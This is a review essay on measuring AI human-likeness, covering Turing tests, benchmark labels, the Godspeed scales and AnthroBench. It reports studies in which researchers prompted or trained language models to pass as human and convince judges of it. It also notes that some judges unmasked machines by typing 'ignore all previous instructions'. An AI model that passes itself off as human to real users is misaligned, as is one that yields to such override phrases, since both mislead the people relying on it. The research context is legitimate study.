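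Dietrich and colleagues use the distinction to argue for machines that resemble people in some ways but not others. People cling to beliefs despite contrary evidence and reason towards conclusions they already like. The researchers want AI to make up for these failings, which it can do only by being unlike us. But they also want AI that is motivated to work in a team, understands what its teammates know and care about, and asks for help when a problem is too hard. A single score for human-likeness would be useless to anyone with these aims, because it would combine resemblances they want with ones they want to avoid.

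Rosenbloom's definition of intelligence, like the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, includes some human-likeness. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) distinguishes three levels of intelligence. The lowest is choosing well in the present, and the next adds learning over a lifetime. The highest, "full-spectrum intelligence", adds a list of things found in people, including language, feelings, purposes and socialisation. Rosenbloom admits that any such list is partly ad hoc. On his definition, a machine without feelings falls short in intelligence, while for Dietrich and colleagues it might only have an unusual psychology.

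### Tests without human answers

According to Ying and colleagues, many tests that claim to measure human-like performance contain no human answers. A model scores a point each time it matches a question's official label, so treating the score as a measure of human-likeness assumes that people would give the same answer.

Ying and colleagues checked that assumption for nine well-known benchmarks, on subjects such as irony, dark humour, moral permissibility and what other people believe. They drew 30 questions at random from each benchmark and collected 2,685 responses from 117 people, recruited through a website for paid research participants. Participants moved a slider from 0 to 100 instead of picking an answer, then used a second slider to say how confident they were. The researchers converted each rating into an answer, for example by checking which side of 50 it fell on for a yes-or-no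 question.

People agreed with the official label 69.7 per cent of the time on average across the nine benchmarks. Agreement was highest, at 88 per cent, for simple ethical questions and lowest, at 45 per cent, for judging whether a remark was supportive, neutral or unsupportive. The official label for "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was "unsupportive", but participants gave the remark an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness. Guessing among three answers would match the official label about 33 per cent of the time, so 45 per cent is slightly better than chance, although Ying and colleagues put chance at 50 per cent and describe the result as below it.

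The average of 69.7 per cent could arise in two ways. Everyone might agree with the label on seven questions in ten and reject it on the other three, in which case a model that matched every label would contradict everybody on those three. Or seven people in ten might accept the label on every question, in which case the same model would always side with the majority but show none of the disagreement. The study had questions of both kinds. Either way, a typical participant would score about 70 on these tests, which nobody would know without human answers. A model that scores 95 is therefore better at predicting the labels than one that scores 70, but it isn't more human-like.

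The second slider showed that people who chose a middling rating were often confident in it. They thought the remark was somewhat supportive or the joke somewhat dark, rather than being torn between yes and no. A test that accepts only yes or no can't record these graded judgments, so it can't show whether a model makes them too. Ying and colleagues add that some disagreement comes from confusing questions, which reveal little about either people or machines.

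### Which people?

Once researchers have collected human answers, they still have to decide whose answers to compare a system with. The average, though the obvious choice, may not describe any individual. In 2015, for example, people disagreed about whether a dress in a photograph was blue and black or white and gold. Their pooled answers suggest great uncertainty about the colours, yet each person was quite sure. A model that hesitated between the two would match the pooled answers but would not resemble any individual viewer.

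Ying and colleagues recommend comparing the full distribution of a model's answers with that of a human population. One measure they suggest, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance one set of ratings would have to move to become the other. Suppose half of a group rates a joke 0 and half rates it 100, while a model always rates it 50. The group and the model have the same average, but the Wasserstein distance between their ratings is 50 points.

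A model can match the spread of human answers on every question and still miss how each person's answers go together. Suppose that, of a hundred people, the same 60 approve of two similar acts and the other 40 approve of neither. A model that judges each act independently, with a 60 per cent chance of approving, reproduces both results. But 48 per cent of the time it approves of only one act, which none of those people do. Ying and colleagues would prefer a model to answer consistently as one particular person, then as another, so that the spread comes from combining their answers.

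Dietrich and colleagues assume that people who want to reproduce human intelligence have the best human performance in mind. No one person is best at science, persuasion and moral judgement, so "the best human" must be a composite of many people. A typical human is almost as hard to find. They suggest counting a personality as typical if it lies within a fixed distance of the average on each of five standard traits. If that distance is one standard deviation and each trait is normally distributed, about 68 per cent of people are typical on any one trait. If the traits were also independent, only $0.68^5$, or about 15 per cent, would be typical on all five.

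Dietrich and colleagues conclude that "human intelligence" may have no coherent definition, whether for individuals, groups or an idealised person. They may be right about human intelligence as a whole, but a researcher can still compare a machine with a stated group of people on a stated task, provided the claim is limited to that group.

How human-like a model appears on silhouettes can depend a lot on which person it is compared with. Kappa between pairs of the ten people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. When Athreya and Malladi compared models with all ten people together, the most human-like models, all commercial systems that answer in words, scored between 0.54 and 0.59. Individual people, each compared with the other nine, scored between 0.31 and 0.62. These models therefore resembled the group more than its average member did, but no more than its most typical member. This is some evidence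 that the models' mistakes on silhouettes resemble those of a typical person rather than an unusual one. Ten people are too few to show whether the same is true of humanity, or of any particular country or age group.

Some reference groups are smaller still. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning test with 37 questions, puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, but only five people supplied the human scores. With so few people and questions, the researchers could say with 95 per cent confidence only that GPT-5 was at the 86th percentile or higher. For another model, the best estimate was the 53rd percentile, with a plausible range from 0 to 91. The test compared ability. A claim about resemblance would need more people, because it has to capture how people differ from one another as well as how well they perform.

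A narrow margin of error can hide uncertainty about the human comparison group. *MuSeToM* (2026), a test of how readers revise their beliefs in response to new cues, recalculated its results 10,000 times with different samples of its stories. The paper acknowledges that the resulting margins account for chance in the choice of stories but not in the choice of people, whose answers came from just three evaluations.

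### Asked or unasked?

Ying and colleagues define human-likeness as a capacity to produce judgements like people's. A model may have this capacity without showing it in ordinary use. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 pence, though the right answer is 5. A model might answer 5 by default but 10 when asked what most people would say.

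A test's instructions determine whether it measures a system's default behaviour or its capacity. Athreya and Malladi asked their models which object was the odd one out, not which one most people would choose, so their results describe default behaviour. GPT-4.5 passed for a person with the help of a persona prompt, so that result describes a capacity. A poor default result may also come from how the researcher gave the test. Ying and colleagues cite Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance, which is what a system does on a given occasion, and competence, which is what it can do.

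Whether a model's capacity to imitate people or its default behaviour matters more depends on the use. Researchers who want models to stand in for survey participants need the capacity, and how the model behaves without an assigned role doesn't matter to them. Someone who works alongside a model needs to predict what it will do next, so its default behaviour matters more. A model that could imitate a cautious colleague perfectly, but did so only when told to, would be no easier to work with.

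Imitation is also an ability. An actor who can play a child, a miser and a king has to understand all three, but need not resemble any of them. A more intelligent model will probably be better at working out what people would say, including their mistakes. If researchers measure human-likeness by how well models imitate people on request, they should therefore expect it to rise with intelligence, even if the same models are becoming less like people in how they behave when not asked to imitate anyone.

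## What does it show when judges mistake a machine for a person?

The Turing test measures how well a machine imitates people on request. Its result is a pass rate, the share of judgments in which judges take the machine for human. Depending on the format of the test, a pass rate of 50% can mean that judges can't tell the machine from a person at all, or that they can tell fairly well, so the rate can't be read as a percentage of human-likeness.

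### Two formats

In a three-party test, the judge talks to a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. A judge who guesses picks the machine half the time, so a machine that nobody can tell from people should score 50 per cent. A lower rate means judges can tell the two apart to some extent, while a higher rate means they tend to pick the machine over the real person.

In a two-party test, the judge talks to one partner and says whether it is a person or a machine. A judge who cannot tell the difference can still give machines a pass rate of 100 per cent by calling every partner human, or 0 per cent by calling every partner a machine. A machine's pass rate therefore means little without the rate at which the same judges call real people human.

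Some researchers have used 30 per cent as the pass mark, because Turing predicted that judges would have at most a 70 per cent chance of being right. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this prediction was not Turing's criterion for passing, and *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) calls the 30 per cent mark arbitrary.

Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, reported an early public test of language models in the two-party format. They analysed 4,730 games on a website where judges had up to five minutes to chat with one partner. Judges took real people for human in 66 per cent of games and GPT-4, with its best prompt, in 50 per cent. ELIZA, a keyword-spotting program from the 1960s, scored 22 per cent, and GPT-3.5, with its best prompt, scored 20 per cent. That gap is too small to show that ELIZA did better, but GPT-3.5 could do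 far more than ELIZA, and its extra ability didn't help it pass. GPT-4's rate ranged from 6 to 50 per cent depending on the prompt, though the lowest figure comes from only 18 games.

GPT-4's 50 per cent doesn't mean that judges were guessing, because they took real people for human more often. A standard model of perception gives a rough idea of what it would have scored in a three-party test. Suppose that each partner leaves the judge with an impression of how human it seems, and that these impressions vary from chat to chat along bell-shaped curves of equal width. In a two-party test the judge says "human" when the impression is strong enough, and in a three-party test the judge picks the partner with the stronger one. If judges take the machine for human in a share $m$ of two-party games and real people in a share $h$, then

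$$P(\text{judge picks the machine}) = \Phi\left(\frac{z(m) - z(h)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $z$ turns a share into a number of standard deviations and $\Phi$ does the reverse. With $m = 0.50$ and $h = 0.66$, the answer is about 39 per cent. If the judges had taken real people for human only half the time, it would be 50 per cent, and if they had done so 87 per cent of the time, it would be 21. One two-party score can therefore correspond to very different three-party scores. Even this conversion is uncertain, since a judge who can compare two replies side by side may notice things that a judge with one partner would miss.

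### One model with and without a persona

In 2025, Jones and Bergen reported a three-party test with one group of 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and another of 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Jones and Bergen (2026) published the results in a journal article, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, and added a longer test.

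Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the hidden person. The judge saw two chat windows side by side, one connected to another participant and one to a machine, and had five minutes to question both. The software delayed the machine's messages so that judges couldn't identify it by how fast it replied. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, and the median game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

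| Machine | Pass rate with students | Pass rate with Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA served as a check on whether judges were clicking at random. If they had been, it would also have scored about 50 per cent, and the other results would have meant nothing. With Prolific workers as judges, ELIZA came within three percentage points of the 30 per cent that some researchers treat as a pass.

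Both prompts instructed GPT-4.5 to convince the judge in a Turing test that it was human. They also contained the participants' instructions, a description of the chat window and some recent news. The persona prompt added a description of the person GPT-4.5 should pretend to be, an introverted young person who used slang. With that addition, the pass rate rose from 36 to 73 per cent.

GPT-4.5's pass rate was much higher with instructions to use slang and admit ignorance, though the model was the same in both conditions. The increase therefore doesn't reflect greater intelligence. GPT-4o and ELIZA also show that the pass rate and intelligence are separate, because they got nearly the same score despite an enormous difference in ability.

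The 73 per cent is a result for the model together with its prompt, which was unusually good. The researchers had chosen that prompt after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study.

Arguably, working out how to seem human takes intelligence, and a cleverer model would have invented a persona for itself. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen similarly suggests that the models can appear human-like but are less able to work out what that takes. If so, the score without a persona partly reflects a lack of that ability. A high pass rate with a persona prompt doesn't show that the model has the ability, because the prompt supplied the missing insight, much as an ARC-AGI-3 harness can contain the solution to a game.

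Training, like prompting, can make a model seem more human-like. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) looked for traits that distinguished the people from the machines in transcripts of Jones and Bergen's games. They combined these traits into a score and trained seven openly available models to raise it. Larger models did not clearly gain more than smaller ones. They then had people compare one of the models before and after training, and report that people more often found the trained version human-like, while its performance on other tests stayed largely the same.

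### Longer conversations and newer models

Five minutes may be too short to catch a good imitator, so Jones and Bergen repeated their test with games fixed at 15 minutes. The 205 participants, all from Prolific, played 396 games and exchanged nearly three times as many messages as in the five-minute test. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers gave its persona to GPT-5. Judges picked GPT-5 over the real person 59 per cent of the time, Llama 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent.

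GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5, but its conversations were also longer, so it may not have been a worse imitator. Llama used the same persona both times, and its rate among Prolific workers fell from 65 to 56 per cent. That drop could be chance, or more time could help judges a little. The researchers didn't test GPT-5 without the persona, so the comparison between prompts comes only from the five-minute games.

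In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran the test in Finland with a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the model to fail because models learn from much less Finnish than English, everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language, and Finns use AI a great deal and might recognise its style. Judges could ask whatever they liked, and each question went to both a person and the model. At the end, 17 of the 36 judges identified the person correctly, 16 chose the model and three were undecided.

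The Finnish researchers gave the model the description of the experiment that participants received and asked it to write a prompt for an AI that had to pass, rather than writing a persona themselves. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. So a newer model can apparently do some of the working out that Bergen found lacking, although the length instruction removed a clue that a judge might have used.

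With so few judges, "no different from chance" is a weak finding, because Finnish judges in general could still be right about twice as often as they are wrong. The study also didn't include ELIZA for comparison, so we don't know whether these judges could have caught a poor imitator. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but the typical judge asked only five questions, so the conversations weren't much longer than the American ones.

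### Machines that speak

Turing had the players type so that their voices wouldn't matter. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) used spoken conversations instead in *Human or Machine?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They tested nine systems that listen and reply aloud, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In a studio, 28 people recorded conversations with the systems, most lasting 20 to 60 seconds. Another 397 people then listened to recordings in an online game and made 2,968 judgments about whether the second speaker was a person or a machine.

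No system passed. Judges took the systems for human between 7 and 31 per cent of the time, depending on the system, and took real people for human 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese. Li and colleagues set the pass mark at 50 per cent, which doesn't suit a test where judges hear one conversation at a time, but the systems also fell well short of the human rates.

The researchers had made the test easier for the machines. They instructed some of the systems to play a human role, such as the speaker's mother or a friend back from holiday. They threw out recordings in which a system revealed what it was, and they evened out the pauses between speakers. They also removed many human conversations with interruptions, because many of the systems couldn't interrupt as people do. The judges could only listen, so they couldn't ask awkward questions.

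To find out what went wrong, the researchers had people rate each conversation from 1 to 5 on 18 dimensions. The systems came close to people at remembering what had been said, staying coherent and pronouncing words correctly. They did worse in these respects:

- Their rhythm and intonation were too regular, and they stressed the wrong words or none.
- They rarely said "um", hedged with words like "probably" or made breathing sounds.
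- Their words expressed less emotion than people's, and their voices expressed less still.
- They agreed, apologised and thanked too much, and they talked like written text. One system greeted a plan to spend five days in Korea with "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!"

These ratings show where the systems differed from people, but not which difference led a particular judge to a verdict. Few of the differences look like a lack of intelligence. A person who never said "um", for example, would not seem unintelligent. Stress is a less clear case, because a speaker has to understand a sentence to know which word to stress.

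Li and colleagues also recorded text-to-speech programs reading scripts, some of them lightly edited human conversations and others written by GPT-4o. Judges thought the speaker was human more often in these recordings than with most of the nine systems, but less often than with real people. A synthetic voice therefore seems to reveal a machine to some extent, even when nearly all the words came from people.

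The typed and spoken tests used different models, prompts and judges, so the difference between their results isn't all due to voice. But a machine could still pass in a chat window and fail on the telephone, so a pass rate is evidence of human-likeness only in the medium of the test.

### What judges go by

Turing imagined judges who would ask for sonnets and set chess problems. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Questions about the weather or about human experiences were among the least useful, presumably because models are trained on so much text about both. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions. These tactics may have helped, or the people who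 thought of them may already have been better judges.

Judges also choose by their idea of what a machine is like. Some thought ELIZA was the human because it was sarcastic, and one didn't think an AI would be so rude. ELIZA's crude replies no longer match what people expect of AI. Ignorance has become a good sign of humanity, and judges who chose a partner as the human because it didn't know something were among those most often right.

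Mistakes can help a machine pass as a person. In a 2023 test, Jones and Bergen varied how many spelling and grammar errors they told GPT-4 to make. With one prompt, the pass rate was 35 per cent when the model made few errors and 50 per cent when it made some. With another, it was 20 per cent with no errors and 24 per cent with a few, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The software also delayed each message by one second plus 0.3 seconds per character and a small random amount, so a 50-character reply took at least 16 seconds. On a test of intelligence, slower and less accurate answers would count against the machine.

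In Finland, informal language misled the judges. Segersven and Henttonen classified the grounds for the judges' 178 interim judgments. When judges relied on language, they were wrong more often than right, usually because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. In one example, a judge asked what advice the players would give their ten-year-old selves and based the judgment on a missing comma and a word like "gonna". Judges did better when they looked for signs of a personal life or drew on what they knew about AI, but half of them started with language.

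Evidence on whether experience helps judges is mixed. In the 2023 test, judges who knew more about language models or had played more games were more accurate. In the speech test, the judges most familiar with AI were right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the least familiar. But in Jones and Bergen's three-party tests, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently made a difference. A good persona may remove the signs that experienced users have learned to look for. The students did somewhat better than the Prolific workers, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus life.

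### Is there no difference, or do judges miss it?

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why a machine might pass. Its text may be no different from human text, so no judge could do better than chance. Or the text may differ in ways that the judges overlook.

Researchers showed 3,824 people a short story involving something like irony or deception, along with two correct answers to a question about it, one written by a person and the other by a GPT model. Each participant made one choice, with some asked to find the human's answer and others the AI's. The researchers also built a simple statistical model that used 12 features of the answers, such as length, typing errors and punctuation.

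The statistical model distinguished GPT-4's answers from people's 98.3 per cent of the time, and GPT-5's 92.5 per cent. The human judges' performance fell much further. When they had to find the human's answer, their sensitivity, a measure on which guessing scores zero, dropped from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5. For a judge with no bias towards the first or second answer, that is roughly a fall from 70 per cent correct to 55 per cent.

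Part of the reason is that judges were still looking for signs of the previous model, GPT-4. It wrote longer answers than people did, and judges had learned to distrust length. GPT-5's answers were no longer than people's, but they had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors, and judges made little use of either clue. When given the same pairs, GPT-5 picked out the human's answer far more reliably than people did.

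Nobody had told the models in this study to imitate people, and judges couldn't ask questions, so the figures don't carry over to a Turing test. But Hasan and colleagues found something similar in Jones and Bergen's transcripts. In the 557 games where both conversations had at least 50 words, the judges had been right 55 per cent of the time. GPT-5 rated each conversation on 32 traits, and a statistical model using these ratings told people from machines in 77 per cent of conversations. Unlike the judges, that model had the advantage of learning from games with known answers. The strongest sign of a person was a brief, casual reply that didn't over-explain, and the second strongest was small typing errors. Slang, playful humour and niche cultural references were weak signs of a machine, which suggests that the machines overdid them.

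A pass shows only that the judges, in the time they had, didn't notice differences between the machine's behavior and a person's, or didn't understand what those differences meant. The machine may not have behaved as people do, and another judge could identify it from the same transcripts.

### Can the pass rate be read as a degree?

In the 2023 test, judges also mistook people for machines in a third of the games with a human partner. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* attributes such results to people's changing assumptions about how good AI is. If judges come to expect more of machines, real people's pass rate can fall without any change in the people. Machines' two-party scores from different years therefore can't be compared unless both studies also report how people did.

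In three-party tests, judges chose GPT-4.5 over the human participant as the person in 73 per cent of games. A perfect copy of a randomly chosen participant would be chosen only half the time, so the higher score doesn't make GPT-4.5 more human than the participants. It shows that GPT-4.5 differed from them in a way that judges noticed but took as a sign of being human. An actor in a beret might similarly seem more French to tourists than a real Parisian does. Anyone who knew about the pattern could have identified the machine 73 per cent of the time by reversing the judges' answers.

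Jones and Bergen acknowledge that such a score might count as failing a test of indistinguishability. They reply that people also vary in how human they seem, so some real people would beat most others too, and that the participants might have matched the model if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. These replies are a good defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 behaved like a possible person, but they don't show that it was more human-like than the people it beat, because the judges compared both with their own idea of a person.

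If two machines face the same judges and human rivals for the same length of time, and both score below 50 per cent, the one with the higher score is harder for those judges to tell from people. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, and equal scores needn't mean equal resemblance. ELIZA and GPT-4o are two points apart, yet they converse in very different ways. Scores also depend on the human rivals. Llama with its persona lost to the students slightly more often than it won, but beat the Prolific workers nearly two times in three.

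A better measure of human-likeness would be how accurately the best available judge, human or statistical, can tell the machine from people. A perfect imitator would keep that accuracy at 50 per cent, the same as guessing. The result would still depend on the medium, the people and the features that the judge can examine, but a machine couldn't improve its score by matching a stereotype. By this measure, the GPT-5 answers in Zhao and colleagues' study were still easy to tell from human ones, with 92.5 per cent accuracy, even though people asked to find the human's answer did little better than guess.

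## What do people's ratings of a system measure?

Most people who use a chatbot know that it is a machine, but it can still seem more or less human to them. Researchers call this impression perceived human-likeness and usually measure it with a questionnaire. They don't have to hide from raters that the system is a machine, as they would in a Turing test, and they can ask how intelligent it seems at the same time. If raters can tell the two qualities apart, a questionnaire would be a cheap way to measure both.

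### The Godspeed questionnaire

The best-known questionnaires of this kind come from Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009), in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*. They gave robot builders five short scales, named Godspeed. For each pair of contrasting words on a scale, the rater marks a point from 1 to 5 between them, and the robot's score on that scale is the average of its marks. One scale covers anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to things that aren't human, and another covers perceived intelligence.

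| Anthropomorphism | Perceived intelligence |
|---|---|
| Fake – natural | Incompetent – competent |
| Machinelike – humanlike | Ignorant – knowledgeable |
| Unconscious – conscious | Irresponsible – responsible |
| Artificial – lifelike | Unintelligent – intelligent |
| Moving rigidly – moving elegantly | Foolish – sensible |

The usual way to build a scale is to write many questions, try them on a sample of people, keep the ones that work and then test the result. Bartneck and colleagues instead took questions from earlier studies and, where necessary, turned them into word pairs. They did test internal consistency, which is how well people's answers to the questions on one scale go together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For $k$ questions whose answers have an average correlation of $\bar{r}$, its standardised form is

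$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

Five questions with an average correlation of 0.5 give a Cronbach's alpha of 0.83, above the customary minimum of 0.7. In the studies that Bartneck and colleagues report, alpha was 0.86 to 0.93 for the anthropomorphism scale and about 0.75 to 0.77 for the perceived intelligence scale.

A high alpha shows that the questions measure something in common, but not what that is. If raters chose the more flattering word for every robot they liked, alpha would be high and the scale would measure liking. To rule this out, a researcher needs evidence from outside the questionnaire. Bartneck and colleagues had such evidence for perceived safety, because 16 people who watched a robot arm move at three speeds reported more anxiety the faster it moved. For human-likeness, the researchers found it "extremely difficult to determine the ground truth", so they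 advised developers to use the scores to compare versions of a robot rather than as absolute amounts.

HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024), an expert review of the questionnaire, finds four of the thirteen steps on its checklist in the original paper. The missing steps include a test of validity and a factor analysis, a method for finding groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. Researchers have still used the scales widely. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a meta-analysis, combined Godspeed ratings from 49 studies with 3,556 participants.

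The word pairs themselves are open to doubt. Scheunemann, Salge and Cuijpers (2020) point out that "machinelike" and "humanlike" aren't necessarily opposites in the way that "unfriendly" and "friendly" are. Bartneck and colleagues had defended such pairs by citing a study in which ratings of human-likeness and machine-likeness had a correlation of −0.23, but that result is better evidence for the critics. Ratings on true opposites would correlate at close to −1, whereas at −0.23 each rating accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. A chatbot that jokes like a friend and recites train timetables from memory may seem both very human and very machine-like. On a single scale between the two words, a rater can only place it in the middle, where they would naturally also place a chatbot that seems neither.

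### Can raters tell human-likeness from intelligence?

In *Revisiting the uncanny valley theory*, Ho and MacDorman (2010) had people rate humanlike characters on the Godspeed scales and found strong correlations between the scales. *Measuring the Uncanny Valley Effect* (Ho and MacDorman, 2017) puts the correlations among anthropomorphism, animacy (how alive something seems) and likeability at 0.67 to 0.89. Perceived intelligence seems to have correlated with them too. Some overlap was inevitable because the anthropomorphism and animacy scales both include the word pair "artificial – lifelike", but likeability shares no word pair with either.

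Two scales that measure the same thing won't correlate perfectly, because each contains some noise. The highest correlation to expect is roughly $\sqrt{\alpha_1\alpha_2}$, where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the scales' reliabilities. In one of the early Godspeed studies, alpha was 0.878 for anthropomorphism and 0.865 for likeability, so the ceiling would be about 0.87. Correlations near the top of Ho and MacDorman's range are therefore about what we would expect if raters were reporting a single impression on both scales. A correlation of 0.67 is more consistent with the scales measuring partly different things.

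There are two possible explanations for the overlap. Ho and MacDorman note that people tend to associate humanness with other positive social attributes, so a rater who likes a character may rate it highly on everything. The qualities may also have occurred together in the characters themselves. If the most human-looking robots were also the most capable, even a careful rater's scores for human-likeness and intelligence would be highly correlated. Ratings of an existing collection of machines can't distinguish between these explanations.

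Choosing different words can remove some of the overlap. To study the uncanny valley, the idea that a robot which looks almost human seems eerie, Ho and MacDorman needed a measure of humanness that didn't already include liking. To revise their scales, they asked 30 people to sort 12 characters into groups and say which words mattered for each group. The characters ranged from a robot vacuum cleaner to animated film characters and two real people. Then 1,311 students rated all 12 on the candidate word pairs, and the researchers checked which pairs were correlated. The resulting humanness scale includes pairs such as "inanimate – living" and "mechanical movement – biological movement". Its correlation with eeriness was only 0.04.

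This shows that people can call something human without praising it, but Ho and MacDorman's new scales don't measure intelligence. HRI Scale Database's *Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)* (2024) describes a scale that measures competence, warmth and discomfort, but has no separate measure of human-likeness.

A direct way to find out whether raters can tell the two apart is to change how human a system seems while leaving its abilities alone. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, did this with 2,400 people in six countries. Everyone talked to the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and knew that it was an AI. The researchers varied two things about it:

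- **Design.** The more human version had a human name and emoji, wrote informally, and varied the length of its replies and how quickly it sent them. The other had a robot emoji and a neutral, steady delivery.
- **Sociability.** The more human version was warm, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other was factual and kept to the task.

On a five-point scale, the human-like design alone raised ratings of "humanlike" by 0.20 points, sociability alone by 0.18, and both together by 0.39, so the two effects added up. Ratings of intelligence and competence didn't change significantly. This suggests that people were reporting more than a favourable overall impression, which should have made a more human-seeming chatbot seem cleverer too.

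This is the best evidence here that raters can tell intelligence and human-likeness apart, but ratings of intelligence had little room to rise. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 90 per cent of users had already rated GPT-4o as at least somewhat intelligent. The later experiment changed only the chatbot's manner, so researchers would still need to compare a weaker and a stronger model with the same manner to learn whether greater ability makes a chatbot seem more human.

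### Thinking and feeling

Ratings of human-likeness may combine several impressions. The psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007) asked people to compare the mental capacities of pairs of characters, among them a baby, a dog, a robot and God. The answers fell along two dimensions. Experience is the capacity to feel things like hunger, fear and pleasure, and agency covers capacities like planning, memory and self-control. People thought the robot had some agency but hardly any experience, while the baby had plenty of experience and little agency.

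An adult human has a lot of both agency and the capacity to feel, so a single question about human-likeness can't distinguish a machine that seems thoughtful but unfeeling from one that seems emotional but scatterbrained. Agency is closer to intelligence than feeling is, but it isn't the same thing, because it includes self-control, which depends as much on character as on ability.

*The right kind of human-like* (Ischen, Wang and Smit, 2026) developed a more detailed set of measures for text chatbots, using responses from 373 people. It divides perceived human-likeness into appearance, capacity and personality. Factor analysis split capacity into four parts (feeling and desiring, communicating, choosing, and thinking) and personality into three (competence, warmth and morality). Feeling and desiring correspond roughly to experience, but choosing and thinking came out as separate parts even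 though both look like agency.

The choice of things to rate may explain part of the difference. A typical adult can both think and choose much better than a baby, so the two capacities look like one when the characters vary this much. Chatbots are much more alike, and raters may notice one that reasons well but only follows instructions. The number of dimensions therefore depends partly on what the researchers ask about and which systems they include.

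Ischen and colleagues treat competence and the capacity to think as aspects of human-likeness. If all their measures were added up, a chatbot that seemed more capable would score as more human-like by definition. To study how perceived intelligence and human-likeness are related, a researcher would have to leave those two measures out of the total. Ischen and colleagues also recommend asking people directly how human a chatbot seems, because the direct and indirect questions measure different things. For example, a user might credit a chatbot with warmth and good judgement and still know it is a machine.

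### What users mention for themselves

A questionnaire can also lead people to express opinions they hadn't formed. In the first of two experiments, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. The chatbot had instructions not to claim human characteristics. Afterwards, 68 per cent rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75 per cent rated it as conscious.

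The researchers also asked people to describe in their own words what made the chatbot seem human or not. Three researchers listed themes from a sample of the answers, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked every answer for those themes.

| What people mentioned | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Flow of the conversation | 32.1% |
| Understanding the user's perspective | 24.4% |
| Speed of response | 22.5% |
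| Authenticity | 18.4% |
| Intelligence | 8.8% |
| Empathy | 5.5% |
| Consciousness, morality, warmth or a soul | under 0.5% each |

Three-quarters of participants called the chatbot conscious when a question used the word, but at most five people out of 1,100 mentioned consciousness unprompted. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may have prompted the idea. They conclude that users judge human-likeness by how a chatbot writes and responds, not by whether it seems to have a mind.

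That conclusion goes a little too far. The open-ended question was about what had made the chatbot seem human, which invites people to list clues. Someone explaining why a neighbour seems angry will mention the slammed door without doubting that she has feelings. Users may likewise have taken a smooth conversation as a sign of consciousness. The gap is still a good reason not to read the 75 per cent as a settled belief, since a rater who has never thought about the matter has to mark an answer.

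The list also helps explain why perceived human-likeness and intelligence can differ. Response speed was among the most common clues, and a developer can adjust it without changing the model.

### Scoring the behaviour automatically

Asking people to rate every new model is slow, so some researchers have tried to predict the ratings from what a model writes. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduced AnthroBench, which counts instances of 14 behaviours that may make a chatbot seem human. They include using "I", expressing empathy, and claiming to have emotions or a body. In one example, a user who gets anxious at parties asks how the chatbot copes, and it replies that it sometimes steps outside for a few minutes.

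AnthroBench works as follows:

1. A language model plays the user and opens a conversation with one of 960 prepared messages. They cover friendship, life coaching, careers and everyday planning.
2. The model under test replies, and the conversation continues for five exchanges.
3. Three other language models check each reply for 13 of the behaviours, and a behaviour counts as present if at least two of them find it. A program counts the "I"s and other first-person pronouns.

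Ibrahim and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and found that they behaved similarly, often expressing empathy and validation but rarely claiming to have a body. Nine of the 14 behaviours first appeared after the first exchange in at least half of the conversations that contained them. The behaviours were also more common in conversations about friendship and life coaching than in those about careers and planning, so a model's score depends partly on what the user talks about.

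To see whether the counts predict what people think, the researchers prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to show either many of the behaviours or few. They had 1,101 people talk to one version or the other for 10 to 20 minutes. On the Godspeed anthropomorphism questions, the version with many behaviours averaged 4 out of 5 and the other 3.25. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had met the more human-like version would give the higher rating about 71 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. In their written descriptions, people who had met that version also more often used terms that suit a person.

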